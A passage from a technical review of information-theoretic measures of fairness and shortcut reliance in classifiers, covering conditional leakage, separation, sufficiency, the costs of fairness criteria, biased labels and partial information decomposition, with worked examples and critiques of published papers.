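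This way of conditioning has a possible weakness. The method trains a separate network for each value of the label, to stop the networks from using the label to guess the attribute. As described, it then pools the guesses and computes the ordinary mutual information between guess and attribute. Suppose an invisible artifact has a 90 percent association with malignancy. A network trained only on malignant images could guess "artifact" every time, and one trained only on benign images "no artifact". Pooling their guesses would bring back the full 0.531 bits. Training with balanced attribute classes, as was done for text, works against this, and so would computing the mutual information within each label.

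On 25,331 skin images from the ISIC 2019 collection, they obtained these scores, which they adjusted for chance:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The attributes at the top of the table have nothing to do with the patient. Drenkow and colleagues think these attributes indicate the camera or the clinic, and networks could recover them even after all the images were resized to the same dimensions. Skin colour was fairly detectable but had no utility, so a model would gain nothing by using it as a shortcut in these data. To estimate the danger, Drenkow and colleagues inserted a fully visible artificial marker that was as informative as the top attributes, then reversed its association with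 the label in the test data. In the worst case, the area under the ROC curve, a measure of accuracy for which 0.5 is chance, fell by about 0.2.

The causal direction was unclear in a task that involved classifying 5,201 passages from doctors' notes by whether they used stigmatising language about a patient. Drenkow and colleagues measured detectability with and without conditioning on the label and found fairly small differences. In two of the three subtasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. Measuring both ways is a sensible precaution when the causal direction is unknown, although agreement between the results doesn't establish which version is correct.

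### Backdoor paths that nobody recorded

The same graph can also be traced from the label, which gives the path $Y\leftarrow C\to Z\to X\to\hat{Y}$ through the background. The aim is then to determine how much of the difference between a model's outputs for waterbirds and landbirds comes from the birds. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) takes this approach and also introduces a training penalty for conditional dependence.

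They define the spurious effect by asking what would happen if someone changed the label and left the backgrounds as they were. In the running example, the partly reliant model answers "waterbird" for 96 percent of waterbird pictures and 4 percent of landbird pictures. Now replace the bird in every landbird picture with a waterbird. The model always recognises the 10 percent that are on water and recognises 60 percent of those on land, so it answers "waterbird" for

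$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.6=64\%$$

of the edited pictures. Of the original 92-point difference, 60 points come from the bird and the remaining 32 are the spurious effect, which comes from the mix of backgrounds. If the prediction were independent of the background given the label, the model would recognise waterbirds equally often on every background. The mix would then make no difference, and the spurious effect would be zero.

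Kavak and colleagues prove this for a general graph in which the label causes the input. The graph can include variables like the background, as well as variables through which the label affects the input indirectly. For example, doctors may treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which then shows up in the X-ray. If the prediction is independent of all these variables given the label, the spurious and indirect effects vanish, and the direct effect of the label is the same whatever values the variables take.

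The proof requires the recorded variables to block every non-causal path between label and input, so it does not cover backdoor paths through unrecorded variables. Zero conditional leakage for one shortcut is therefore no evidence about another. Suppose 90 percent of waterbird pictures and 10 percent of landbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, and that within each type of bird the signature is unrelated to the background. A classifier that uses only the signature is 90 percent accurate. Its conditional leakage about the background is zero, but the whole 80-point difference between its outputs for waterbirds and landbirds is spurious.

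### Whether association through a backdoor path is unfair

When $Z$ is a background, blocking the backdoor path makes sense because the aim is to find out whether the model uses it. When $Z$ is a sensitive variable, someone might object to the disparity itself, whichever path produced it. Researchers disagree about this even when they use nearly the same example.

Chiappa and Isaac describe an employer who hires based only on education. Education also influences religious participation, so hiring and religion are associated through the path $\text{religion}\leftarrow\text{education}\to\text{hiring}$. They define unfairness in a dataset as the presence of an unfair causal path that starts from the sensitive variable, which here is religion. Because the arrow between education and religion points into religion, they conclude that this path is not a problem.

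Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, describe a company that hires only highly educated applicants, in a society where education reduces religious participation. A rejected applicant sues, and the court finds a large disparity between believers and non-believers. Measures of causal effects find nothing, because changing an applicant's religion would not change the decision. Zhang and Bareinboim call the mechanism "spurious discrimination" and define a measure for it:

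$$SE=P(\text{hired if a non-believer}\mid\text{believer})-P(\text{hired}\mid\text{non-believer})$$

The first term is the rate at which actual believers would be hired if they were not believers. Suppose half of all applicants are highly educated, and that 30 percent of the highly educated and 70 percent of the rest are believers. The company hires 30 percent of believers and 70 percent of non-believers. Removing the believers' religion would not change their education, so they would still be hired at a rate of 30 percent. The spurious effect is therefore $-40$ points, which is the entire disparity.

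The disagreement is partly about words. Zhang and Bareinboim also treat education as a legitimate criterion here, and the company cites the backdoor path in its own defence. For them, "discrimination" can describe the mechanism behind a disparity before anyone has decided whether it is justified. But they also seriously consider removing the spurious part of the disparity, which comes from the backdoor path. In a simulation with a total disparity of 0.352, the spurious part was 0.231, the direct part 0.075 and the indirect part 0.046. Eliminating the spurious part reduced the disparity more than eliminating either of the others.

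Suppose the label $Y$ records whether an applicant can do the job, and that all highly educated applicants can and no others can. The marginal leakage of the hiring decision is then 0.119 bits, which reflects the disparity that concerns Zhang and Bareinboim. The conditional leakage is zero, which is consistent with Chiappa and Isaac's view that the decision is unobjectionable.

Chiappa and Isaac's rule works well when the common cause raises no fairness concern, but it depends heavily on which variable counts as sensitive. Suppose colleges turn away applicants from families of a certain faith, and children usually adopt their family's religion. An employer who hires by education then passes on the colleges' discrimination. If the sensitive variable is the applicant's own belief, the discrimination follows $\text{belief}\leftarrow\text{family}\to\text{education}\to\text{hiring}$, a backdoor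 path that the rule would exclude. If the sensitive variable is instead the family's religion, the same discrimination lies on a causal path, and the rule would allow it to count as unfair.

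## Separation: how conditional leakage relates to fairness criteria and accuracy

A prediction satisfies separation if it is independent of the sensitive variable among people who share a label. For a yes-or-no decision, every group must have the same true and false positive rates, which is why researchers also call the criterion equalized odds. The equation $I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)=0$ describes both a lender whose two rates are the same in every group and a bird classifier whose predictions don't depend on the background within each type of bird.

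This equation is equivalent to separation, because conditional mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent given the third.

Some looser criteria require only one term of the average over labels to be zero. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, or $I(\hat{Y};Z|Y=1)=0$. A lender that satisfies it approves the same share of borrowers who will repay in each group, but may approve different shares of those who will default. Predictive equality requires equal false positive rates, or $I(\hat{Y};Z|Y=0)=0$.

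Sufficiency swaps the roles of label and prediction. It requires the label to be independent of the sensitive variable among people who received the same prediction, so approved applicants must be equally likely to repay regardless of group. The sufficiency gap, $I(Y;Z|\hat{Y})$, measures violations of this criterion.

### One identity for three criteria

The chain rule can split the information that label and prediction jointly carry about the group in two ways, depending on which variable comes first:

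$$I(Y;Z)+I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)=I(\hat{Y};Z)+I(Y;Z|\hat{Y})$$

Rearranging gives

$$I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)=I(\hat{Y};Z)+I(Y;Z|\hat{Y})-I(Y;Z).$$

Conditional leakage is therefore the marginal leakage plus the sufficiency gap, minus the association between the labels and the group. The model affects every term except the last. In the running example, where label and background agree 90 percent of the time, the last term is 0.531 bits.

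| Predictor | Marginal leakage | Sufficiency gap | Conditional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the background | 1 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Same answer for every picture | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Wrong on a random 10% of pictures | 0.320 | 0.211 | 0 |
| Wrong on 40% of mismatched pictures, otherwise right | 0.673 | 0.004 | 0.145 |

In each row, the first two numbers add up to 0.531 more than the third, apart from rounding.

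Sufficiency is a poor test for shortcuts. The model that copies the background passes it perfectly, because its output already reveals the background and $Z$ adds nothing. The partly reliant model almost passes, although it misses 40 percent of waterbirds on land and none on water. Sufficiency measures only the small difference in how often its "waterbird" predictions are right, which is 96 percent of the time on water and 100 percent on land.

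### Why the criteria conflict

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the positive label. When base rates differ, $I(Y;Z)$ is positive, and the identity implies that no predictor, however accurate, can satisfy both statistical parity and sufficiency. If both held, conditional leakage would equal $-I(Y;Z)$, but conditional leakage can't be negative.

Parity and separation can hold together, as they do for the predictor that always gives the same answer. But with a binary label, only useless predictors manage it. Under separation, a group's approval rate is

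$$FPR+\text{base rate}\times(TPR-FPR),$$

where $TPR$ and $FPR$ are the true and false positive rates that the groups share. Groups with different base rates can have the same approval rate only if $TPR=FPR$, in which case the decision contains no information about the label.

Separation and sufficiency together require the prediction to carry exactly as much information about the group as the label does. A perfect predictor meets this requirement, but a realistic one usually fails. Suppose 50 percent of applicants in one group and 20 percent in another would repay a loan, and a lender approves 80 percent of those who would repay and 20 percent of those who would not in both groups. Separation holds, but 80 percent of approved applicants in the first group repay, compared with 50 percent in the second, so sufficiency fails. Approval multiplies the odds of repayment by $0.8/0.2=4$ in both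 groups, from 1:1 to 4:1 in the first and from 1:4 to 1:1 in the second. Because the groups start with different odds, multiplying both by the same number leaves them different unless that number is zero or infinite, which happens only when the decision determines the label.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) credits Chouldechova with this result for yes-or-no predictions, and Kleinberg and colleagues with a similar one for predicted probabilities.

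The identity also limits how much a separated prediction can reveal. Setting conditional leakage to zero gives

$$I(\hat{Y};Z)=I(Y;Z)-I(Y;Z|\hat{Y})\le I(Y;Z),$$

which is a theorem in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024). If the lender's two groups are equally large, the labels carry 0.073 bits about group membership. The decisions carry 0.024 bits, and the sufficiency gap is the remaining 0.049. A lender that keeps to separation can reduce its marginal leakage further only by widening the sufficiency gap by the same amount.

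### What parity costs and what separation permits

Zhao and Gordon prove that if a predictor satisfies parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference in their base rates:

$$\text{Err}_0+\text{Err}_1\ge|\text{base rate}_0-\text{base rate}_1|$$

As with the Amazon reviews, equal approval rates require some wrong decisions when base rates differ. For the lender, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points, so at least one must be 15 percent or more. The sum gives both groups equal weight whatever their size, so overall accuracy can still be high if the errors fall on a small minority.

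Zhao and Gordon tested how much accuracy is lost when parity is enforced, using US census data from 1994, where the label is an income of at least 50,000 dollars. The base rates are 31.0 percent for men and 11.3 percent for women, so under perfect parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 19.7 points. They trained one network normally and others against an adversary, a second network that tries to predict sex from the features. With ordinary training, the parity gap was 18.9 points and the error rates summed to 27.5 points. With the strongest adversary, the gap was 2.8 points and the sum was 36.0. Zhao and Gordon also show that a remaining parity gap lowers the minimum sum by the same amount, here to 16.9 points. The trained network's sum was about twice that minimum, so the theorem doesn't account for all of its loss in accuracy. The difference between the groups' error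 rates barely changed, from 11.5 to 11.2 points.

Separation has no such minimum, because a perfect predictor satisfies it. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) also shows that, under separation, the parity gap is at most the gap in base rates. This bound is the counterpart of $I(\hat{Y};Z)\le I(Y;Z)$. The lender approves 50 percent of the first group and 32 percent of the second, a gap of 18 points, compared with 30 points in the base rates.

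Groups can still have different overall error rates under separation. If the lender instead turned down 40 percent of reliable borrowers and approved 5 percent of the others, it would be wrong about 22.5 percent of the first group and 12 percent of the second. Zhao and colleagues therefore train their models both to satisfy separation and to keep both kinds of error low.

### The same decomposition in data collection

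Hedman, Alger and colleagues (2026), in *FairBED*, arrive at the identity from a different problem. They study Bayesian experimental design, which chooses measurements that will be as informative as possible about an unknown quantity $\theta$. They want the data $D$ to reveal little about a sensitive quantity $\phi$, and show that

$$I(\phi;D|\theta)=I(\phi;D)+I(\theta;\phi|D)-I(\theta;\phi).$$

Replacing the data with the prediction, $\theta$ with the label and $\phi$ with the group gives the identity above. The term corresponding to the sufficiency gap is what they call coupling, the relationship between the target and the sensitive quantity that remains once the data are known.

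Hedman and colleagues then assume a "fair world" in which $\theta$ and $\phi$ start out independent, so the last term vanishes and conditional leakage is the sum of marginal leakage and coupling. Testing a classifier on balanced data has the same effect. But independence in the fair world is a modelling choice, whereas $I(Y;Z)$ is a property of the labelled dataset.

One of their examples shows why marginal leakage isn't enough. Let $\phi$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, draw $\theta$ from a normal distribution centred on zero, and measure $D=\phi\theta$ plus noise. $D$ has the same distribution for both values of $\phi$, so marginal leakage is zero. But if $\theta$ and the noise both have variance 1, someone who sees $D$ and then learns $\phi$ will estimate $\theta$ as $\phi D/2$, which has opposite signs for the two groups. Coupling and conditional leakage are therefore both positive.

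In their experiments, each penalty mainly reduced the quantity it targeted. On a census task with 400 acquired labels, they compared penalised selection with random selection. They measured how well an adversary could guess sex from the other attributes, and how much changing the recorded sex altered the predicted probability of a high income.

| How the data were selected | Income accuracy | Adversary's accuracy | Effect of sex on prediction |
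|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 82.9% | 75.4% | 0.059 |
| Penalty on marginal leakage (weight 10) | 79.6% | 66.3% | 0.055 |
| Penalty on coupling (weight 10) | 74.1% | 68.0% | 0.033 |
| Penalty on conditional leakage (weight 1) | 75.6% | 65.5% | 0.030 |

With a weight of 10, the conditional penalty reduced accuracy in predicting income to 66.6 percent, on data where guessing gives 50 percent. In a separate sensor-placement task, penalising only marginal leakage could make coupling worse than using no penalty.

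### What a given amount of leakage allows

Zero leakage has a clear meaning, but a trained model will usually have small positive leakage. If the two groups are the same size within each label, the bound linking mutual information to the parity gap also applies within labels. When the gap in error rates is the same for every label, it is at most $\sqrt{2\,I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)}$, with leakage in nats, so a leakage of 0.01 nats allows a gap of about 14 percentage points. If all the leakage comes from a label that covers half the data, the gap for that label can be 20 points.

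The size of the gap depends on the error rates and group sizes. The cases below have the same error rates for every label.

| Size of smaller group | Error rates in the two groups | Gap | Conditional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% and 57% | 14 points | 0.010 nats |
| 50% | 0% and 3% | 3 points | 0.011 nats |
| 1% | 25% and 91% (minority) | 66 points | 0.010 nats |
| 1% | 0% and 100% (minority) | 100 points | 0.056 nats |

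In the last row, the model is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority, which is the largest possible difference between the groups. Yet the leakage is 0.056, about what a 33-point gap between groups of equal size would produce. This is the maximum, $H(Z|Y)$, for a 1 percent minority, so dividing by the maximum would give a score of 1 and reveal the disparity. The third row would still score only 0.17.

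Xu gives a more general guarantee, which covers anyone who audits the model's predictions. An auditor assigns a number $h(\hat{Y})$ to each prediction and a number $g(Z)$ to each group, then checks whether the two go together among people with the same label. If both numbers lie between $-1$ and $1$ and average zero within every label, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(\hat{Y})\,g(Z)\mid Y\big]\Big|\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)}.$$

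The inner expectation is the covariance that the auditor finds within one label, and the outer expectation averages its size over the labels. The bound holds for every choice of $h$ and $g$, so a model with 0.01 nats of leakage cannot have an average covariance above 0.141. The bound is nearly exact for the first row of the table, where the largest average covariance from any test is 0.14.

The guarantee is weak for small minorities, because the covariance also weights people equally and the minority contains few of them. In the last row, the largest covariance any auditor could find is 0.0101, although the correlation coefficient, which divides by the standard deviations, would be 1. Xu uses a similar case to show that no bound of this kind holds for correlation, which can stay at 1 while the leakage shrinks towards zero.

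### When separation costs accuracy

To study what separation costs, Xu plots a model's utility $u=I(\hat{Y};Y)$ against its leakage $v=I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)$. Xu's budget identity limits their sum:

$$u+v=I(\hat{Y};Y,Z)\le I(X,Z;Y)+H(Z|Y)$$

The model here may receive $Z$ as a separate input alongside $X$. Utility can't exceed the first term on the right, which is the information the inputs contain about the label. The second term is the usual upper bound on leakage.

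A yes-or-no output carries at most one bit in total, so $u\le 1-v$, and more leakage lowers the maximum possible utility. The identity doesn't imply that more utility always requires more leakage. In the running example, a perfect classifier has more utility and less leakage than one that copies the background.

A conflict arises when the shortcut contains information about the label that the rest of the input lacks. This happens with the blurred birds, where the shape $X$ predicts the label correctly 80 percent of the time and the background $Z$ does so 90 percent of the time.

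| Rule | Accuracy | Utility $u$, bits | Leakage $v$, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 80% | 0.278 | 0 |
| Answer "waterbird" only if shape and background both indicate it | 85% | 0.452 | 0.137 |
| Follow the background | 90% | 0.531 | 0.469 |

These rules are the corners of the frontier for yes-or-no answers, which is the best utility available at each level of leakage. The mirror image of the middle rule, which requires both cues before answering "landbird", does equally well. To reach a point between two corners, one can toss a coin for each picture to choose the rule, then publish the result of the toss with the answer. Users of the answer then know which rule produced it, so both utility and leakage are averages of the two rules' values. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two rules gives 0.365 bits of utility and 0.069 bits of leakage.

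Xu proves that this works in general. With published randomisation, the frontier is the concave closure of the frontier for deterministic predictors, so straight lines fill in any dips. Each further reduction in leakage therefore lowers utility by at least as much per bit as the one before. Switching from the background rule to the middle rule removes 0.332 bits of leakage and lowers utility by 0.079 bits. Removing the last 0.137 bits of leakage lowers utility by another 0.174 bits.

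Xu also gives conditions under which the conflict is unavoidable. The first is that $X$ and $Z$ are independent given the label, as shape and background are here. The second is the overlap condition, which rules out the case where label and background agree perfectly. In that case, copying the background would give perfect utility with no leakage. Under these conditions, the best utility without leakage is the best that $X$ alone can provide. The proof fixes the predictor's $Z$ input at a single value. If the predictor satisfied separation, this does not change the relationship between prediction and label, so $Z$ was not contributing any utility.

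For the blurred birds, any utility above 0.278 bits therefore requires some leakage. A model that outputs a probability could reach 0.636 bits by using both cues, because the background adds 0.358 bits once the shape is known. With sharp pictures the background adds nothing once the shape is known, so maximizing utility does not conflict with avoiding leakage.

The independence condition is hard to meet. A whole photograph, for example, includes its background and so cannot be independent of it. Xu acknowledges that raw data may violate the condition and suggests transforming the inputs first. On census data, a network trained without the sensitive variable had almost no leakage, which is at least consistent with the condition.

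### Designing a representation that satisfies separation

Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint*, look for a representation that satisfies separation by construction. Their designer sees the data $X$, such as a CV, but neither the label nor the sensitive variable, and has to choose features $F$ that solve

$$\max I(F;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(F;Z|Y)=0,\quad I(X;F)\le r.$$

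The limit $r$ forces the representation to compress the data. A further constraint keeps the distribution of $Z$ given each value of $F$ within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of its overall distribution. When $\epsilon$ is small, a squared distance approximates mutual information, and the largest singular values of a matrix give the best direction in which to move the probabilities. The resulting representation is a single fair bit whose two values move the probabilities in opposite directions.

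Like Xu, they assume that the data $X$ and the sensitive variable $Z$ are independent given the label $Y$. Their features $F$ are computed from $X$ alone, so every possible representation satisfies $I(F;Z|Y)=0$ and the separation constraint is redundant. Only the compression limit and the tolerance $\epsilon$, which bounds marginal leakage, restrict the representation. The method therefore doesn't show how to remove a visible background from a photograph's features.

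The tolerance also yields little information about the label. In their numerical example, the formula gives about 0.002 nats at $\epsilon=0.02$, out of 0.65 nats of uncertainty. The example runs up to $\epsilon=0.05$, where the same approximation implies that $F$ carries 0.70 nats about $X$. That exceeds both the compression limit of 0.2 and the entropy of $X$, 0.56 nats, so the approximation is no longer valid by that point.

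### Whether equal leakage implies equal worst-group accuracy

Mehta proposes a much stronger connection between leakage and accuracy, claiming that if a model's conditional leakage differs by at most $\epsilon$ between two problems, its worst-group accuracy differs by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\epsilon}/\eta$. Here $\eta$ measures how much the inputs of the two problems overlap within each label. If this were true, measuring leakage on one dataset would help predict failures on another, whether the cause was a spurious correlation, unfairness or group imbalance.

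Mehta tested the claim on datasets including Waterbirds, CelebA, coloured digits, census incomes and online comments, using three network architectures and a neural estimator of mutual information. The main comparison covers six pairs of problems. Within each pair, leakage differed by 0.09 to 0.24 and worst-group accuracy by 1.9 to 5.8 points. Mehta reports a correlation of 0.94 between the two differences.

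That number makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The six printed pairs actually give a correlation of 0.99, and some of them conflict with the paper's table of baseline results. The paper reports a 5.1-point difference in worst-group accuracy between CelebA and the online comments, but in the baseline table the difference is 10.1 points with ordinary training and 11.7 with each of three methods for reducing bias. It reports a 3.7-point difference between CelebA and the census data, but their baseline figures with ordinary training are 47.2 and 71.2 percent.

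The proof also fails at its first step, which bounds worst-group error by $H(Y|Z)+I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)$. The copying model violated this bound on strongly skewed data, but the bound fails even when label and group are unrelated. Suppose 10 percent of people in each group have a disease and a model predicts that everyone is healthy. Its conditional leakage is zero and $H(Y|Z)$ is 0.469 bits, so its worst-group error should be at most 47 percent. Its worst-group error is actually 100 percent, because it misses everyone with the disease. Mehta derives the bound from Fano's inequality, which puts a lower limit on an error rate but no upper limit.

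A simple case contradicts the theorem, so a different proof would not fix it. Suppose a model follows one cue that is right 95 percent of the time in one problem and 60 percent in another, with the same accuracy in every group. Conditional leakage is zero in both problems, so $\epsilon=0$ and the theorem implies equal worst-group accuracy. But worst-group accuracy is 95 percent in the first problem and 60 percent in the second. Low overlap does not explain the difference, because $\eta$ is 0.65 and Mehta expects the equivalence to break down below about 0.2.

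Leakage does limit how far a group can fall behind others with the same label. Applying Pinsker's inequality to a single group gives

$$P(\text{error}\mid y,z)\;\le\;P(\text{error}\mid y)+\sqrt{\frac{I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)}{2\,P(y,z)}},$$

with leakage in nats. With 0.01 nats and four equal groups, the second term is 14 points. For a group as rare as waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, it is 65 points. The first term doesn't depend on leakage at all, so predicting worst-group accuracy also requires the error rate for each label. When leakage is zero, worst-group accuracy is simply the accuracy on the worst label, which for the model that calls everyone healthy is zero.

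## What conditioning excuses: biased labels, permitted features and hidden dependence

Conditional leakage compares only cases with the same label, so it treats any difference in labels between groups as legitimate. That is reasonable when the label is a bird's species, which is a biological fact, but harder to defend when the labels are past human decisions, such as which applicants a company hired.

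Suppose half of a company's applicants are women, and half of each sex can do the job. Past managers hired every capable man, 60 percent of the capable women and nobody else. The company trains a model on these decisions, so $Y$ records who was hired, not who was capable. The table compares a model that reproduces the decisions perfectly with one that selects exactly the capable applicants.

| | Copies past decisions | Selects the capable |
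|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the recorded labels | 100% | 90% |
| Capable women selected | 60% | 100% |
| Marginal leakage | 0.030 bits | 0 |
| Leakage given the recorded label | 0 | 0.088 bits |
| Leakage given actual capability | 0.118 bits | 0 |

On the data the company has, the fair model looks worse in both accuracy and conditional leakage. The difference comes from the capable women whom the managers rejected, who make up 10 percent of applicants. The fair model selects these women but no men labelled "rejected", so anyone who knows the label can infer the women's sex from the model's output. Training the model to reduce conditional leakage would therefore push it towards the managers' discrimination. The last row of the table ranks the models correctly, but it requires a record of capability, which the company lacks.

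Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) give a similar example with numerical scores in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*. Each past hiring score is the sum of a coding test score and an aptitude test score, and the aptitude test gives one sex an extra point. A model that predicts the hiring scores perfectly has zero conditional leakage but reproduces the aptitude test's bias. Dutta and colleagues accept conditioning on the label when the label is a justified measure of what the job requires.

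The problem can also arise in data that isn't about people. If annotators who couldn't make out a blurred bird had guessed its type from the background, the shortcut would be part of the label, and a model that made the same guesses would have no conditional leakage.

### Unfairness that training adds to fair labels

The reverse can also happen, where the labels are fair but the predictions are not. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, measure this by comparing the gap between two groups' average predictions with the gap between their average labels:

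$$ITV=\big|E(\hat{Y}|Z=1)-E(\hat{Y}|Z=0)\big|-\big|E(Y|Z=1)-E(Y|Z=0)\big|$$

They call this difference "introduced total variation". In one example, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a test, based only on whether they studied maths or statistics. Maths graduates pass 51 percent of the time and statistics graduates 49 percent. Since 80 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women studied maths, the pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 points. But if the model has to answer yes or no, its most accurate strategy is to predict that every maths graduate will pass and every statistics graduate will fail. It then predicts a pass for 80 percent of men and 20 percent of women, a gap of 60 points. A model that outputs the probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 instead adds nothing to the original gap.

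Conditional leakage is 0.278 bits for both models, because the outputs 0.51 and 0.49 identify an applicant's degree just as well as "pass" and "fail" do. Mutual information depends on whether outputs can be told apart, not on how far apart they are.

Zero conditional leakage does offer some protection. Ashurst and colleagues also define introduced mutual information, $I(\hat{Y};Z)-I(Y;Z)$, which can't be positive when conditional leakage is zero. If labels are binary and predictions lie between 0 and 1, introduced total variation can't be positive either.

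Training can add a gap between groups even when the labels show none. Ashurst and colleagues adapt Chiappa and Isaac's example of a music course, in which 95 percent of talented students and 5 percent of the others pass the final test, whatever their gender. The first test is biased, because all talented men pass it but only 90 percent of talented women do. Among untalented students, 5 percent of each gender pass it. A model that estimates the probability of passing the final test from the result of the first gives women an average 4 percentage points lower than men.

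Giving the model each student's gender removes this gap. The prediction for women who failed the first test rises from about 0.10 to 0.14, and that for men who failed it falls to 0.05. Ashurst and colleagues prove that this remedy works in general for the best possible predictor under losses such as squared error, where the best prediction is the expected label. They also note a drawback: the prediction for women who passed the first test falls slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903.

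The remedy removes the gap between the averages, but it also raises conditional leakage from about 0.01 bits to a full bit. The model now has four possible outputs, and each occurs for only one gender, so anyone who sees the exact output knows the student's gender. In Chiappa and Isaac's linear version, knowing the gender let the model recover a student's aptitude exactly, and leakage fell to zero. A single pass or fail doesn't contain enough information to recover aptitude exactly.

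To see how common introduced unfairness might be, Ashurst and colleagues generated random causal models whose graphs allowed it. The best yes-or-no predictor had an introduced total variation above 0.01 in 20 percent of 1,000 models. With the better-behaved losses, introduced total variation exceeded 0.01 in 16 percent of another 1,000 models.

Another of their examples involves a degree that an employer might reasonably consider. Human reviewers value maths and statistics equally, at 5 points, but unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. A model learns to predict their scores from the degree alone. If 80 percent of the mathematicians are men and 80 percent of the statisticians are women, its best predictions are 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics. The gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, but the model now scores statistics lower than maths because most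 of the statisticians are women. Conditional leakage is zero, since the reviewers' score already reveals the applicant's gender. Conditioning on the degree also gives zero, since the degree determines the prediction.

### Conditioning on permitted features

US employment law allows some criteria that disadvantage a group if the job requires them. Under this business-necessity defence, a fire department can require applicants to lift heavy weights because firefighters have to carry people out of burning buildings. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose aptitude tests it did not consider job-related. The Equal Pay Act similarly allows pay differences that are due to merit or seniority.

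In *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features*, Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) turn this idea into a measurement problem, which they develop further in the longer paper on feature exemptions. They divide a model's inputs into critical features $X_c$, which the employer may use even if they cause disparity, and general features $X_g$, which may improve accuracy but should not add disparity. The method takes as given the legal and ethical judgement about which features are critical. Disparity explained by the critical features is exempt, and the rest is non-exempt.

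The longer paper defines total disparity as $I(Z;(\hat{Y},U))$, where $U$ is the hidden causes other than $Z$ that determine the features. Total disparity is zero exactly when changing $Z$ would never change the prediction.

An obvious measure of the non-exempt part is $I(\hat{Y};Z|X_c)$, which conditions on the permitted features instead of the label, so label bias doesn't affect it. To test it, let $Z$ (the applicant's sex), $U_1$ (coding ability) and $U_2$ (general knowledge) be independent fair bits, and let the coding test be the only permitted feature.

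1. If the coding test is biased, with score $Z+U_1$, and the model adds $U_2$ from a fair aptitude test, then the output carries 0.311 bits about sex. The coding score accounts for all of it, and the conditional measure is zero, as it should be.
2. If the coding test is fair and the aptitude test is biased, with score $Z+U_2$, the conditional measure is 0.5 bits. This is also sensible, since the disparity comes from a feature without an exemption.
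3. If the coding test is biased but the model ignores it and judges ability $U_1$ directly from code samples, then sex has no effect on the output. The conditional measure is nevertheless 0.5 bits.

The third result is a false alarm, because conditioning on the coding score creates the dependence. An applicant with a score of 1 has either the ability or the extra point for sex, but not both, so learning their ability reveals their sex. The score is a collider, like death in the example with disease and wounds.

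### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Dutta and colleagues use partial information decomposition to separate such false alarms from real disparities. It splits the information that two variables $A$ and $B$ jointly carry about a third, $Z$, into four parts, none of them negative:

$$I(Z;(A,B))=Uni(Z:A\setminus B)+Uni(Z:B\setminus A)+Red(Z:A,B)+Syn(Z:A,B)$$

Unique and synergistic information have the same meaning as in the analysis of the Waterbirds data. Redundant information is available from either variable alone.

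Dutta and colleagues illustrate unique, redundant and synergistic information with three independent fair bits, $Z=(Z_1,Z_2,Z_3)$, and a separate coin $N$. $A$ contains $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and $Z_3\oplus N$, and $B$ contains $Z_2$ and $N$. The symbol $\oplus$ means XOR, which is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. $Z_1$ is only in $A$, so it is one bit of unique information. $Z_2$ is in both, so it is one bit of redundant information. Finding $Z_3$ requires combining $Z_3\oplus N$ from $A$ with $N$ from $B$, so it is one bit of synergistic information.

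Now let $A$ be the prediction and $B$ the label. The two kinds of leakage are then

$$I(\hat{Y};Z)=Uni(Z:\hat{Y}\setminus Y)+Red(Z:\hat{Y},Y),$$
$$I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)=Uni(Z:\hat{Y}\setminus Y)+Syn(Z:\hat{Y},Y).$$

Conditioning on the label removes the redundant information, which is the aim, but it also adds the synergistic information. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$I(\hat{Y};Z)-I(\hat{Y};Z|Y)=Red(Z:\hat{Y},Y)-Syn(Z:\hat{Y},Y).$$

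This difference is one form of interaction information (some authors reverse the sign). It corresponds to the overlap of all three circles in Seo and colleagues' Venn diagram, and it is negative whenever synergy exceeds redundancy. In the disease-and-wounds example, the predictor that uses only the disease has zero marginal leakage, so its unique and redundant information must both be zero. Its 0.19 bits of conditional leakage are therefore all synergy.

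In the running example, almost none of the conditional leakage is synergy. The partly reliant model has 0.673 bits of marginal leakage at 90 percent agreement. Redundant information can't exceed the 0.531 bits that the label carries about the background, so at least 0.142 of the model's 0.145 bits of conditional leakage are unique information.

Discarding the synergy and keeping only the unique part would lose about half of the warning signal just because the test data were balanced, even though the model's reliance on the background is the same on both datasets. On balanced data the label carries no information about the background, so redundancy is zero and all of the model's marginal leakage, 0.119 bits, is unique. The other 0.117 bits of its conditional leakage are synergy.

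These figures follow from the equations and the requirement that no part be negative. In general, though, there are only three independent equations for four unknown parts, so one part needs a separate definition. Dutta and colleagues use one that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014:

$$Uni(Z:A\setminus B)=\min_Q I_Q(Z;A|B)$$

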